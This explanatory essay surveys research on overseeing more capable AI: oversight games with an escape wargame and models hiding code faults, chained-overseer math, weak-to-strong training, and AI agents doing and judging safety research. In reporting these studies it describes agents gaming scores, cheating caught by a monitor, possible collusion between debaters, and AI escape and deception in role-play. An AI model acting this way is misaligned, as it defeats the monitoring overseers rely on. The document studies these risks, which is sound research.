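In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks a winner. In the code game, one model must hide a fault in a program and another must decide whether the program contains one. In the wargame, one model plays an AI trying to escape from an imaginary company, a second plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates the results.

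The table shows how each side's rating changed as the models became more capable. It also gives Engels and colleagues' estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Opponent's rating | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
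| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Hidden faults in code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest result, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The wargame had the lowest result even though greater ability helped the monitor more than the escaping AI, presumably because the AI had an advantage from the start.

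These estimates are a weak guide to real oversight. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 is wider than the range that Engels and colleagues tested. In the code game, even the strongest models barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The much worse figure of 10% comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

The games are also much simpler than real work. Engels and colleagues point out that describing an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out, and that the hidden faults were often obvious to humans. The models behaved deceptively because they were instructed to. The debate game relies on the two debaters opposing each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. No person acted as overseer in any game, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

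### Chains of overseers

People might not have to oversee a very capable system directly. They could use a model they trust to check a slightly stronger one and, once they trust that one, use it to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It works only if every check succeeds. If a chain has ten checks and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

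Suppose the final system is Δ points above the first overseer in general ability, and the chain covers this gap in n equal steps. Let m_G be the number of rating points an overseer gains in the game for each point of general ability, and m_H the number its opponent gains. Let d be the overseer's head start, meaning its rating lead over an opponent with the same general ability as the first overseer. Counting the checks from j = 0, the overseer's lead at check j is

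D_j = d + m_G·jΔ/n − m_H·(j + 1)Δ/n.

The Elo formula turns each lead into a chance of success, p_j, and the chance that the whole chain works is p_0 × p_1 × … × p_(n−1).

In an invented example, the head start is 300 points and both slopes are 1. With a gap of 400 points and two steps, the overseer's lead at the first check is 300 − 200 = 100 points, which gives a 64% chance of success. The lead at the second check is 300 + 200 − 400 = 100 points, so the chance is again 64%. Both checks succeed about 41% of the time. If the first overseer checked the final system directly, it would be 100 points behind and succeed 36% of the time, so the intermediate overseer helps slightly.

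With a gap of only 50 points, adding the same intermediate overseer lowers the success rate from 81% for a direct check to 69%. Each of the two smaller checks succeeds 83% of the time, barely more often than the direct check, and both have to succeed.

| Overseer's slope | Opponent's slope | Gap of 50, one check | Gap of 50, two checks | Gap of 400, one check | Gap of 400, two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
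| 1 | 1 | 81% | 69% | 36% | 41% |
| 2 | 1 | 81% | 70% | 36% | 54% |
| 1 | 2 | 76% | 63% | 5% | 5% |

At a gap of 400, swapping the slopes changes the two-step chain's success rate from 54% to 5%, because the gap's effect depends on the slope that multiplies it. In a single check, the overseer's lead is d − m_HΔ, so if the opponent gains nothing from being more capable (m_H = 0), even an enormous gap Δ doesn't reduce that lead. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to whether people can check a more capable system's work.

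For a slightly superhuman system, the head start matters more than the gap. With no gap, the overseer in this example already fails 15% of the time, and a gap of 50 points adds 4 to 9 percentage points. Engineers could probably gain more by making the task easier for the overseer than by closing the gap. For instance, they could require simpler code or give the overseer more time.

A company would have to repeat this process for every new generation of models. If oversight fails with probability p each time, and the company repeats it at intervals of τ, the chance that it has never failed drops to one half after

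τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p).

If a new model arrives every three months and each check has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one check has failed reaches 50% after about 20 months. With a 1% chance of failing, it takes about 17 years. Engels and colleagues tested only single checks and calculated the results for chains of them, so these figures don't account for mistakes that several overseers share.

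### Training a strong model with a weak one

Overseers also check a model's answers during training, to tell it which ones to imitate. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the overseer is less capable than the model. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people training superhuman AI. The strong models sometimes gave better answers than those they were trained on.

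Researchers measure how well a strong model learns from a weaker one by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. If the strong model is instead trained on the weak model's answers and is right 70% of the time, it has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. In the example above, the strong model would be right about 65% of the time with the researchers' best method and 79% with the agents'.

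That result does not mean AI has solved the problem of supervising a more capable system. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another promising method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. Scoring the methods also required correct answers, which people may not have when a system's work is beyond them.

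Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising them would have. They expect this advantage to shrink if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that nobody can follow.

### AI agents doing safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to retrain a small open model, trying one method after another for up to 48 hours and sharing their results.

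Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another, the ordinary average is 34% but the geometric mean is 16%. This made it harder for agents to succeed by exploiting a single test.

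For all ten behaviours, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly by about two points, the highest score would be around five points too high. Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct comparison.

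The agents seemed to need little human guidance. In April, the newsletter Import AI (2026) wrote that the only meaningful role left to people in the weak-to-strong project was proposing research directions, since agents did better when researchers assigned them different ones. Chen and colleagues later found that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

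Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to the case of a slightly weaker overseer. They assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of capability. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. They rejected any solution that made the model more likely to detect that it was being tested. But the audit covered only the ten behaviours, and the early version had already had some relevant training.

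All this work depended on people already having good tests. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous behaviours have no test, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to study. Others may appear only after days of work, which makes each experiment slow. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of these became a reported method. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this is weak evidence about how well a monitor would catch agents that were.

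### AI judging safety research

Choosing what to research is much fuzzier than improving a test score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Even the experts often disagreed. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% among judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%.

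The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would get 46 right on average, give or take about five, so even this model did only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

An answer in this test counts as right if it matches what experts preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model did very little thinking. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

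Models do much better when experiments can show whether their choices were good. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed the experiments, and a separate AI agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with about 2.3 times less computation (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4 times).

Models may be excellent at pursuing a given question and still be poor at choosing one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found this pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when comparing AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models matched the researchers' broad directions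 but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, a proposal that differs from what people published isn't necessarily worse.

### Using AI to help people check AI

An AI assistant whose judgement is weaker than a person's can still be useful, but the person shouldn't defer to it. Suppose a researcher picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time, an assistant does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are right about 83% of the time when they agree, and the researcher is right about 69% of the time when they disagree. A disagreement alone should therefore never change the researcher's choice, but it is a good reason to spend longer on the decision.

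Assistants can help more by turning a hard judgement into an easy one. If an assistant only calls a 200-page safety report unconvincing, the reader has little to check. If it says a calculation on page 90 uses the wrong figure, the reader can check that in minutes, even if the assistant is more capable than the reader or has bad aims. Debate relies on the same idea, since a judge may be able to settle a long argument by examining one crucial step.

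This works less well when a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a serious problem for AI-written research, because agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions. Existing methods for dividing a question into easier parts don't handle such connections well when people combine the answers.

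Bowkis and colleagues also argue that human review could make the remaining errors harder to find, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. When developers reward agents for work that reviewers approve, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the other mistakes remain. Review also takes a long time. An expert who spent one hour on each of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would need 40 working weeks.

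A company can therefore hand AI much of the checking that has a clear right answer, such as running tests, repeating calculations and looking for known kinds of fault. Its experts would then have more time to decide whether the tests measure the right things and whether the evidence justifies releasing a model. The experiments give little reason to hand those decisions to AI yet, though models may get better at making them.

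Researchers can measure how much an AI assistant helps people check work before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors in a set of research papers and counting how many reviewers catch with AI assistance. They also suggest giving non-experts questions that normally only experts can judge. This imitates people overseeing a more capable system, but experts can still check the answers. A team that caught 95% of the hidden errors would have good evidence that it could find errors of those kinds. It would know less about the mistakes a more capable system might make, because the people who hid the errors could include only those they had thought of.
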